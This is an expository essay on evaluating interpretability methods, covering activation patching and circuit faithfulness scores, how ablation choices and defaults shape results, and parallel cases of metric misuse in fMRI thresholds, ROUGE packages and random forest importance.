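A latent can track a concept that the model never uses. To find out what a model does use, researchers replace some of its internal activations while it runs and record how the output changes. They use these interventions both to find circuits and to score them. Interventions give stronger evidence than correlations, but the score depends on which activations the experimenter chooses to replace and what they put in their place.

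### Copying an activation between prompts

The basic technique is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the same model:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
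3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one from the first run.

If the patched run moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component matters for the answer. Researchers often measure this change in logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the patched run. The patch restored (−2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 25% of the difference. Repeating this for every component shows which ones matter most.

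### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) used a more targeted version of patching to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper identified a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

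"Interpretability in the Wild" scored its circuit by ablating the other attention heads, which means replacing their outputs with something uninformative. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives. In the full model, the logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than for the wrong one. With only the circuit intact, this difference fell by 0.46 to 3.10, so the circuit preserved 3.10 / 3.56 = 87% of it.

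Several decisions went into that number. Replacing outputs with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a typical non-zero value. Wang and colleagues therefore used each head's average output on similar sentences with three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name should come next, but not which name. They also left the MLP layers running. When they knocked out all of those layers except the first, the model could no longer do the task.

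Wang and colleagues knew that a good score was not enough. They built a simpler circuit that left out some of the heads they had found, and its gap from the full model was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the circuit they considered more complete.

### Which components look important?

Zhang and Nanda varied the details of patching and found that different components stood out. An earlier study corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the subject's embedding, and found that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda also got a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible when they swapped in a different subject instead. Across their tests on this task, noise made the peak two to five times as high as swapping did. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, the difference went the other way.

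Adding noise may disrupt the mechanism under study. On normal sentences, the name mover heads put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name. Swapping the names preserves this pattern with the roles reversed, but after noise is added, the heads put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

The choice of metric also affects which heads an experiment detects. Two heads in the indirect-object circuit work against the right answer. Swapping names lowers the probability of the original answer to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most another 0.03. For this reason, one of the two heads fell below the detection threshold when its effect was measured by probability. Both were detected using the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

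Finally, the results depend on which word the experimenter corrupts. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they changed the second "John", but found all three with almost every technique when they changed the earlier mentions of both names. They recommend swapping tokens rather than adding noise, measuring the logit difference, and corrupting different words in turn.

### One circuit, many scores

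Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, asked how much the score of a fixed circuit can vary. They listed six choices behind an ablation, besides the output measure, and compared seven earlier studies. No two had made the same six choices. They then changed the test of the indirect-object circuit:

| Original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
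|---|---|---|
| Ablate whole heads | Ablate connections between components | Higher |
| Replace with an average activation | Replace with an activation from one other prompt | Lower |
| Treat token positions separately | Ablate at every position | Lower |
| Average over about seven prompts per template | Average over more prompts | Higher |
| Average the logit differences, then take the percentage | Take each prompt's percentage, then average | Higher |

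Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does. Miller and colleagues got scores above 100% when they ablated connections at specific positions, the test that best matches how Wang and colleagues had described their circuit.

The choice in the last row of the table can change the result a lot. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average of 2 by the full model's average of 2.25 gives a score of 89%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%.

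Dividing by a small number also explains the most extreme scores. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts that scored tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined such cases on similar tasks and called this variation "largely benign". Extreme scores mostly occurred where the full model gave both answers nearly equal probability, and the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. They therefore advise against using the score to compare prompts. But even the middle half of Miller and colleagues' scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, so a good average is weak evidence that the circuit works on a typical prompt.

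### The replacement is part of the question

Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs rather than trained. One of these models calculates, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position. If the experimenter replaces that connection's activation with zeros, the information is lost, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. It doesn't count if the experimenter uses the activation from another input instead, because positions are the same in every input and the replacement changes nothing.

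An earlier study tested search algorithms against a ground-truth circuit based on one kind of ablation (replacing activations in the model), but the algorithms used another kind and appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used matching ablations for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly. The researchers concluded that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit unless the ablation is also specified.

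The same applies to the indirect-object task. Replacing activations with zeros tests for every component the model needs to produce the right name, including those that determine that a name should come next. Replacing them with an average over sentences about people doesn't test for those components, because the average preserves the information that a name should come next. A commenter on the forum version of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* pointed out, and the authors agreed, that even "mean ablation" is ambiguous, because an average over ordinary web text should remove about as much as zeros do.

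Some of the disagreement between scores is therefore harmless if researchers state which question they are asking. Stating the question doesn't excuse disagreement caused by the number of prompts averaged or the order of averaging, because nobody would mention those choices when describing what a circuit does.

*Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes a less arbitrary replacement for a component's output, the constant that harms the model's performance least. This removes one decision, but using that constant still addresses only one of the questions a researcher could ask about a circuit.

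### Examples, defaults and a benchmark

Miller and colleagues released their code as a library, AutoCircuit, which supports zero, mean and resampled ablation. The example on the library's front page uses an average over corrupted prompts at each token position, while the example in its guide, *Other Features*, uses activations from another prompt. Neither example is presented as a recommended default, but users who copy different examples will run different tests. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a newer library, reports several checks instead of one number because the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods.

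Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, took the opposite approach and fixed the choices for everyone. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark supplies the corrupted prompts and uses the logit difference. They observe that faithfulness is "often defined ad hoc", and define it as

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing)),

where *m* is the logit difference and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. They compute *f* for circuits of many sizes and summarize the curve in two ways. One is the area under the curve, which rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other is the average distance from 1, which rewards circuits that match the model. A circuit that leaves out the harmful heads might reach an *f* of 1.3, which improves the first score but counts as an error of 0.3 in the second.

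Here are some results for the indirect-object task. The last column comes from a model with a planted circuit and measures how well each method separates the circuit's connections from the rest (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

| Method | Distance from 1, GPT-2 | Distance from 1, Qwen 2.5 | Planted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
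| Gradient estimate of patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Estimate averaged over several steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Random circuits do badly on the two real models, so the distance score does measure something. But exact patching, which the gradient methods only approximate, does worse than random on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, and they note that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Information flow routes, which link components whose vectors are similar, match one of the best methods on the planted circuit but do far worse on the distance score. This is only one planted model, but it suggests that a score based on interventions may favour methods built on the same interventions.

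*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four search methods on models with planted circuits, using 30 random seeds per task. Among circuits of the same size found by the same method, a worse circuit sometimes got a higher faithfulness score than a better one. How often this happened depended on the intervention used for scoring.

### Many circuits that fit equally well

More than one explanation can pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Even a simple function like XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, can be computed in more than one way. A program can check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it can check whether either "first but not second" or "second but not first" holds.

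A circuit explanation has to identify both an algorithm and the part of the network that carries it out. In the small networks studied, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. More than one answer met the usual criteria at every stage.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses requiring only that an explanation predict the model's behaviour or let people control it. An engineer who wants to switch off a behaviour may not care that another circuit would have worked too. But a researcher who claims to have found *the* algorithm needs a reason to reject the alternatives, which a perfect faithfulness score doesn't provide.

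Tiny networks might be unusual, so *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

In larger models, researchers can't list every circuit, but they can repeat a search and compare the circuits it finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the overlap between circuits as the intersection over union of their connections. When they redrew the prompts at random from the same dataset, the average overlap was 0.56. They suggest 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

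They also tried seven settings of the search on a small Llama model, which had to name a year later than the one in the prompt. Six of the resulting circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, so they looked equally good. Yet their overlap with a reference circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. Overlap went even lower on the indirect-object task, to 0.07, but that instability is less surprising because those circuits didn't work. They had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

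Some of the instability comes from the search method. When Wu and colleagues changed how the gradient estimate weights each step, the circuits they found were at least as stable as before, and often more stable. Some also seems to come from the model. In GPT-2 small, sentence templates for the same grammar task fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. An average over templates may therefore describe a circuit that the model does not use on any single template.

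Different circuits could be different descriptions of one mechanism, as the title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices using AutoCircuit and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

### Do interventions avoid the faults of correlations?

Interventions avoid one problem with probes, which can find information that the model ignores. Patching a component that the model ignores leaves the output unchanged. Interventions can also lead to predictions about new inputs. Because their circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the other name too ("Mary had a good day."). GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary examples. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the additional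 text alone wasn't responsible. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, but it could have exposed a wrong account of the mechanism.

Ablation can put a model in a state that never occurs in normal use, just as blacking out pixels does for an image classifier. Patching in activations from a realistic prompt reduces this risk, but it also brings in the other prompt's answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit for naming which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced activations throughout the model with averages, it was left guessing, with about 33% accuracy. Using activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport instead reduced accuracy to 0%, because they supplied a wrong answer.

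Redundancy can hide important components too. As the forum post *How to Think About Activation Patching* explains, removing one of two components changes nothing if either is enough to produce the answer, whereas removing either one destroys performance if the model needs both. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. They also checked whether the circuit and the full model still performed similarly when the same heads were removed from both. Random removals revealed little, but by searching deliberately, they found sets of heads whose removal made the two logit differences diverge by 3.09, almost as much as the intact circuit's entire logit difference of 3.10.

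Findings about one model may also not carry over to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes several ways they might. For example, the other model may have components that perform the same function, sit in the same position, or appear at the same stage of training. To compare these, Trott examined heads that attend to the previous token in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models. The heads consistently appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied considerably more than their timing. Trott measured only attention patterns, which do not establish what the heads do. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium and again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names.

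## How does a quick metric become a standard?

Researchers used most of the metrics in the previous sections for years before anyone tested them thoroughly, but software played a different part in each case. The table gives the year each metric came into use, the year a popular library or benchmark suite included it, and the year of the first serious test.

| Metric | First use | Library or suite | First serious test | Years from use to test |
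|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights as explanations | 2014 | 2018 (BertViz) | 2019 | 5 |
| Gradient maps for images | 2013 | 2019 (Captum) | 2017 | 4 |
| Gradient norms for text | 2016 | 2019 (AllenNLP Interpret) | 2021 | 5 |
| Top 0.5% of a neuron's activations | 2017 | none (spread from paper to paper) | 2023 | 6 |
| Automatic explanation scores | 2023 | 2025 (SAEBench) | 2025 | 2 |

Some of these dates are debatable. Code for gradient maps circulated before Captum. Bau and colleagues published their rotation control in the same paper as their cut-offs, so the 0.5% threshold had received some testing in 2017. The gap for explanation scores disappears if we count the small 2023 study that compared trained and random one-layer transformers.

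The 2017 date for image maps refers to two tests that Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that many methods can produce different maps for two networks that give the same outputs. Kindermans and colleagues found that many maps change when the experimenter alters the input in a way that doesn't affect the predictions. The first test's requirement that the two networks have the same map is open to dispute, because faithful explanations should differ if the networks work differently inside.

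In every row, people used the metric before they tested it. Only for gradient norms on text did a library clearly come before the test. Jain and Wallace's paper on attention appeared only two months after the BertViz repository, so they were probably responding to an existing habit. Tests of image maps came before Captum, and one library for scoring circuits, AutoCircuit, came from the researchers who had shown how fragile those scores are. So a metric has often already caught on by the time a library includes it. Libraries may have more effect on how far the metric spreads afterwards and how long it lasts.

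### Cheap numbers with suggestive names

The simplest explanation for a metric's success is that it is easy to compute. Getting attention weights takes one option in the Hugging Face library and a gradient norm takes one backward pass, while deleting each word in turn takes a separate run of the model for every word. But ease can't explain why researchers choose one easy metric over another. Gradient times input is about as easy to compute as the gradient norm, and an average over the embedding is as easy as its L2 norm.

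A metric's name may also help it become standard. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) object to technical terms whose everyday meanings suggest a claim that nobody has argued for, such as "curiosity" for a training technique. "Attention" and "saliency" have the same problem, since both suggest importance.

Lipton and Steinhardt also describe how a guess can turn into an accepted fact. The paper that introduced batch normalization, a technique for training networks faster, said that it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", but never specified how to measure that shift. A later paper called the problem "well-known", although other research suggests that the explanation may be wrong. Lipton and Steinhardt speculate that the field's rapid growth made such lapses more common by leaving fewer experienced reviewers per paper, and that journalists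 and investors rewarded bold claims with attention. Several of their bad examples come from their own papers.

### Convincing pictures

Leavitt and Morcos put much of the blame on pictures, which can make people feel that they understand a network whether or not the pictures are faithful. They give an example from Ferenc Huszár of a neuron that responds to random noise, like the static on an old television. Real static almost never looks plain grey, because the chance that all the pixels in a 10,000-pixel image come out close to grey is practically zero. But each pixel is most likely to be close to mid-grey, so the single most probable image is a plain grey square. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal input may therefore return that square, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the neuron detects grey.

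Two user studies that Leavitt and Morcos cite suggest that saliency maps are more convincing than useful. In one, people who saw maps for a model that answers questions about images got no better at predicting its behaviour. In the other, maps helped people only slightly in predicting a network's output on new images.

Tutorials brought attention visualizations to people who might never have read the research. In *Visualizing Transformers for NLP*, Braşoveanu and Andonie (2020) examined about 50 papers and added a separate category for tutorials, such as Vig's series on BERT, because people had made so many visualizations just to teach how transformers work. They also describe grids of attention weights as widespread in the papers, and observe that visualizations are often an afterthought for researchers developing a new model. Their survey does not establish that tutorials led readers to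 treat attention as an explanation.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes et al., 2022) reviewed 312 papers from major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, each of which introduced a method for explaining machine learning models. A third of the papers evaluated the method only with anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. Quantitative evaluations appeared in 58% of the papers and user studies in 22%. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved experts in the relevant field.

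The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, but quantitative evaluations can also favor plausible explanations. Papers that measured only one property of their explanations often measured what Nauta and colleagues call coherence, or agreement with what people already know or believe. They list 62 papers that compared explanations with the answer domain knowledge would suggest, 18 that used synthetic data with a known answer, and only five that randomized the model's parameters. The last number is low partly because Adebayo and colleagues proposed that check only in 2018.

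### Following earlier papers

Once several papers report a metric, anyone comparing a new method with theirs has a reason to report it too. This is sensible even for authors who doubt the metric, but it makes the metric look better supported than it is. Mu and Andreas adopted the 0.5% threshold by citing Bau and colleagues, and Google cited wide use as one of its reasons for choosing the gradient norm. A benchmark suite strengthens this incentive because omitting a score leaves a visible gap in the results. SAEBench, one such suite, became a standard in about a year.

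Lipton and Steinhardt mention a similar problem in information retrieval, the study of search engines. A 2009 review found that many papers had compared their systems with the same weak baselines. This made the papers comparable, but because the baselines were weak, each paper could report an improvement even though the improvements added up to little progress.

In most of machine learning, a bad method scores badly on a public test and researchers lose interest in it. Interpretability metrics rarely face such a test because nobody knows the right explanation. Two activation thresholds from 2017 show the difference. One is used in neuron coverage, which engineers can check by counting defects, and strong evidence against that metric had appeared by 2020. The other is a 0.5% threshold, and La Rosa and colleagues' study of the activations below it came out in 2023. This is only one pair of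 metrics, but it fits the idea that a metric lasts longer when its errors have no visible consequences.

### Brain scans and the default threshold

The clearest numbers on how software settings spread come from brain imaging. Functional MRI (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain, and software tests each small volume, or voxel, for a response to a task. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to identify their emotions. Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish* recounts that a cluster of voxels in the region of its brain appeared to respond. A scan contains about 130,000 voxels. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive, about 130 would appear active even if none responded to the task.

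The salmon was an argument for correcting the statistics for the number of tests. In one common correction, researchers choose a cut-off for single voxels, then test whether the voxels above it form a larger cluster than chance would produce. In 2016, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson tested this procedure on scans of people who were resting, so any apparent response to a task had to be false. *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), a NISOx blog post by one of them, summarizes the results. With a voxel cut-off of *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one false cluster was 50% or more, although the procedure is supposed to limit it to 5%. With a cut-off of 0.001, the error rate was much lower but still usually above 5%.

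The choice of cut-off therefore mattered a great deal. Woo, Krishnan and Wager (2014), in *Cluster-extent based thresholding in fMRI analyses*, surveyed 814 studies from 2010 and 2011 and found that the software's default was the largest determinant of the cut-off. A breakdown on the NISOx blog covers the 480 studies that reported enough detail. Of the 298 studies that used the program SPM, where the default was 0.001, 206 used 0.001 and 20 used 0.01. Of the 68 that used FSL, where the default was 0.01, 44 used 0.01 and 11 used 0.001.

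This is strong evidence that users tend to keep the default, but the default may not have caused every choice. Some laboratories may have chosen FSL because they wanted a lenient cut-off, and some students may have learned both the program and the cut-off from their supervisor. Still, there is no obvious scientific reason for FSL users to have needed a cut-off ten times as lenient.

Sometimes researchers did pick a tool for a particular step. A post from Stanford's Center for Reproducible Neuroscience describes a growing number of papers in which researchers used SPM or FSL for most of the analysis but switched to AFNI for the correction. AFNI's correction tool had a bug that made large clusters seem less likely to arise by chance than they were. It therefore produced more positive findings, which the post suggests made it attractive. Even without intending to cheat, researchers who try two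 tools and keep the one that gives positive findings will tend to select the one with the bug.

Researchers sometimes also cite precedent to justify choices that the original source never recommended. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* examined 225 papers that cited an article recommending lenient, uncorrected thresholds. Of these, 152 used the article to justify their own threshold, but only 30 of the 152 used one that it had recommended. Some of the others used stricter thresholds, so these figures don't show that most of them lowered their standards.

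The critique produced a dubious number of its own. The 2016 paper gave the impression that its findings cast doubt on all 40,000 or so fMRI studies, and the press repeated the figure. NISOx blog later made a rough estimate:

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600.

The factors are the shares of papers that contained original data, corrected for multiple tests, used clusters for that correction, and chose a cut-off of 0.01 or higher. The blog rounds the result to about 3,500 papers and adds that a study with a strong effect could still be right. It uses the same method to estimate that another 13,000 papers made no correction for multiple tests.

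### A coding error in ROUGE

ROUGE scores machine-written summaries by their overlap with summaries written by people. Researchers have also used it for other tasks, such as captioning images. The original program dates from 2004, and many developers later wrote their own versions or wrote code to make the original easier to use. Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, compared 17 such packages with the original on about 13,000 summaries. Only one package made no errors. According to Grusky, nobody had validated any of them in this way before.

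One of the errors shows how a default can spread without anyone having chosen it on purpose. ROUGE combines precision (*P*), the share of the machine's text that matches the reference, with recall (*R*), the share of the reference that the machine's text covers. The general formula is

*F* = (1 + *β*²)*PR* / (*R* + *β*²*P*),

and the standard version sets *β* to 1. A package developed at Microsoft set it to 1.2, which gives recall more weight. Grusky traced the value to a mix-up between two settings of the original program, one of which belonged to a different variant of ROUGE. If precision is 0.3 and recall is 0.5, the standard score is 0.375 and the Microsoft package gives 0.393. On a set of news summaries, the change raised one common ROUGE score by 1.21 points out of 100, more than twice the average gap of 0.53 between the top five models. The package became the usual choice for evaluating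 image captions, so hundreds of papers reported inflated scores.

Grusky reviewed 2,834 papers that used ROUGE. Only 35% cited a software package. Of those, 755 cited one with errors and 244 cited a correct one. If the papers without a citation used faulty packages at the same rate, more than 2,000 papers in total used one. But some errors were small. For example, Google's package gave wrong scores for 14% of summaries on one ROUGE variant and none on another. A paper that compared two models using the same package could still have ranked them correctly.

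Comparing scores across papers is riskier still, because only 5% of the papers listed the settings they had used. To demonstrate the problem, Grusky took a baseline that copies the first three sentences of each article and scored it using a faulty package and settings chosen to raise the result. Its score rose from 40.34 to 73.89, compared with 47.78 for the best published model.

This case also complicates the argument about ground truth, because a known correct answer helps little if no one compares the metric with it. The original ROUGE program provided the correct output, so anyone could have checked a new package against it in an afternoon. Nobody did for years, perhaps because the code ran without errors and the scores looked normal.

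### A flaw that came before the library

A library can also adopt a metric after researchers have published evidence against it, as happened with impurity-based importance for random forests. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the data according to the value of one variable. Impurity-based importance adds up how much the splits on each variable help separate the classes. The algorithm already calculates how much each split helps as it builds the trees, so the importance scores take almost no extra computation.

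The scores favour variables with many different values. A tree can split the data by customer number in thousands of places, and one of those splits will probably look useful by luck. A yes-or-no variable offers only one split. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues demonstrated this bias in *Bias in Random Forest Variable Importance Measures* in 2007. The Python library scikit-learn first appeared in 2010, and its random forests return these scores under the name `feature_importances_`.

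The scikit-learn documentation warns that impurity-based importance scores can mislead for variables with many unique values. It suggests permutation importance instead, which measures how much shuffling a variable's values worsens the predictions. But the `feature_importances_` attribute still contains the impurity-based scores, so users who don't read the warning get the biased measure. Permutation importance requires importing a separate function.

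None of these cases isolates the causal effect of including a metric in a library. Woo and colleagues surveyed published studies, and Grusky counted citations and tested code, so neither could observe what the same researchers would have done with different software. A change in a package's default settings would come closer to an experiment. For example, one ROUGE package in Grusky's review began to reduce words to their stems by default in August 2020, which raises scores. Comparing its users' papers from before and after that date could show how many people accept the default, though other habits might have changed at the same time.

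### After the critique

After a critique, people may abandon a metric, add a caveat or carry on as before. Caveats are easy to find, for example in the documentation of BertViz and scikit-learn. Developers can add them with little effort and without breaking anyone's code, but they help only the users who read them. By April 2025, developers had made 816 copies of the BertViz repository, according to Ecosyste.ms. That number doesn't show how many of them knew about the caveat or used attention weights as explanations.

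Brain imaging has better data on what users did. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) examined 388 studies from 2017. Among those that used cluster-based thresholding, 53% had a cut-off more lenient than 0.001 or didn't report one, down from 61% in Woo and colleagues' survey. For FSL users, the share with a cut-off of 0.001 or stricter rose only slightly, from 20% to about 23%, and most kept the software's default of 0.01.

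Yeung collected the studies only a year after the 2016 paper, so many of the researchers had probably finished their analyses before it appeared. But Woo and colleagues had already recommended a cut-off of 0.001 in 2014. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, a reply to the 2016 paper, argues that the method fails only with a lenient cut-off and that this was already well known. If so, specialists knew about the problem, but most FSL users had not changed their practice.

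The practice that the salmon study criticized, reporting uncorrected statistics, did decline. Only 4.4% of the 2017 studies did this, compared with 41% in a sample from 2007 to 2012. Part of the fall may come from differences between samples, because two surveys of leading journals had found 19% and 6% for 2010 and 2011. Reviewers may also notice a missing correction more easily than a lenient setting within a correction.

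Researchers kept using ROUGE despite doubts about its validity and errors in its software. In *why is rouge so popular*, Reiter (2022) wrote that he knew of no solid evidence that the score predicts how useful a summary is in practice. The limited earlier work he knew of, including a study from 2005, had not found good correlations between ROUGE scores and usefulness. That study appeared within about a year of ROUGE's introduction, yet Grusky found that the metric's use kept growing.

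It is harder to document when a metric is abandoned, because researchers rarely announce that they have stopped using one. Chanin's advice to drop two of the SAEBench scores is recent, and it is too early to know whether others will follow it. In explainable AI more broadly, old metrics seem to accumulate. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) collected 362 publications that introduced or used automatic metrics for explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. It reports that the field still has no agreed protocol for choosing metrics, and that many studies still rely on anecdotal evidence.

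### The case for quick metrics

Researchers sometimes have good reason to use a metric before anyone has validated it. Lipton and Steinhardt report an objection from readers of their early drafts, who compared research to stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. That method takes many rough steps instead of a few exact ones and usually reaches a good solution faster. A field that publishes quickly and corrects itself later might also progress faster. For example, deep learning became famous when a neural network won an image recognition contest in 2012. The paper describing that network introduced several techniques without testing them separately, and some turned out to be unnecessary. Those tests might not have been worth the delay.

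Researchers are also more likely to test a widely used metric. Few would spend months refuting one that appeared in a single paper, so the metrics with the worst reputations may just be the ones examined most closely. Some popular metrics did well when tested. The L2 norm found nearly all the planted tokens in BERT, and intersection over union passed checks that most competing metrics failed. A rule against untested metrics would have kept both out of use for years.

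These are good arguments for using quick metrics in exploration. If a developer looks at a heatmap, suspects one line of a prompt and then edits that line, the heatmap doesn't need to be valid, because the edit tests the suspicion. Leavitt and Morcos also want researchers to start from intuition, as long as they then state a falsifiable hypothesis. The arguments are weaker when the metric is the result, or when a library presents it to thousands of users who will not run a second test.

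Skipping validation often saves little time. Lipton and Steinhardt say that their standards usually take only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing. Leavitt and Morcos point out that Adebayo and colleagues reached most of their conclusions about saliency maps using only randomization and a rank correlation. Both methods were available in 2013, when Simonyan and colleagues published their maps.

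Lipton and Steinhardt agree that the field corrects itself, but argue that this happens through repeated debate about standards. Interpretability research offers some support for this. Lee and colleagues judge that studies using newer, intervention-based methods include testable hypotheses more often than the work Leavitt and Morcos criticized, though many of the hypotheses are still weak. To make a claim about a faulty component properly testable, they want researchers to identify a stable unit inside the model, predict what changing it will do, and specify what result would count as failure.

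## Which tests can expose an invalid metric early?

A few extra runs of existing code would have exposed many of the faults in popular interpretability metrics. Other faults show up only in models whose inner workings researchers know in advance. These models take longer to make, so it makes sense to start with the quicker tests. No single test catches every fault, and most can also reject a metric that works.

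### Run it again

The easiest test is to compute the metric again with a different random seed. The seed can determine which texts the program samples, which latents it scores and which weights a probe starts with. If the score changes from run to run, a small gap between two models may be noise.

Chanin calculates how large a gap has to be. Suppose a researcher scores two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) once each. If a single score has variance *σ*², the difference between two scores has variance 2*σ*² and standard deviation *σ*√2. Nobody knows *σ* exactly, so the researcher scores one SAE several times and uses the standard deviation *s* of the results. The minimum reliable difference is

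*t* · *s* · √2,

where *t* comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the error in *s*. With five runs and a 95% test, *t* is 2.78 and the minimum is about 3.93*s*.

TPP, one of the SAEBench scores, had an *s* of 0.021 when it switched off 50 latents, so the minimum gap needed to tell two SAEs apart is about 0.083. A score of 0.150 is 60% higher than a score of 0.094, but the gap of 0.056 is too small to establish that the higher-scoring SAE is better. Averaging *S* runs per SAE changes the √2 in the formula to √(2/*S*). With three runs per SAE, the minimum falls to 2.27*s*, or 0.048, so a gap of 0.056 would be large enough. (Chanin's text gives 1.6*s* for three runs, which doesn't match the formula.) The 95% applies to a single comparison. Ten equally good SAEs make 45 pairs, and about two of those pairs would appear to differ by chance.

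Researchers can easily underestimate the noise. Chanin turned off the reuse of stored activations so that the runs would be independent. Noise also differs between SAEs. For the same TPP score, *s* was 0.021 on an SAE for Gemma 2 2B but 0.003 on one for Llama 3.1 8B, so researchers should measure the noise on an SAE like the ones they want to compare.

A noisy metric can still be valid, and averaging over more runs may make it useful. Chanin points out that even an arbitrary function of the latents would pass a repeatability test if it gave the same answer each time.

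### Compare with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison between trained and random networks into a hypothesis test for any method with a numerical result:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record the result, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Make *B* copies of the network with new random weights.
3. Apply the same method to each copy, which for a probe means training a new one.
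4. Count the copies that do at least as well as the trained network. If there are *k* of them, the p-value is (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of coming first out of 21 would be 1/21.

Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained network with an accuracy of 0.80, where guessing would give 0.50. If 20 random networks average 0.70 and all score below 0.80, the effect is 0.10 above the control, compared with 0.30 above guessing. The p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is the smallest possible with 20 random networks and just under the usual limit of 0.05. If one random network had reached 0.80, the p-value would be 2/21, or about 0.095. A researcher who tests each of BERT's 12 layers and corrects for the number of tests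 needs a p-value of about 0.004, which takes at least 239 random networks.

Random networks can do this well because traces of words like "awful" survive in their later layers, where a probe can pick them up.

"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" applied the test to BERT with 20 random copies. For sentiment, the probes used each layer's average activations on 1,000 film-review sentences. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, the middle layers beat the random copies, though by much less than they beat a simple baseline, which shows that the test can reject a doubtful finding without rejecting a solid one.

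The sentiment result means that the probe's accuracy was not good evidence that BERT represents sentiment. BERT may still represent something about it, since the advantage over random copies grew in the later layers and might be significant in a larger experiment.

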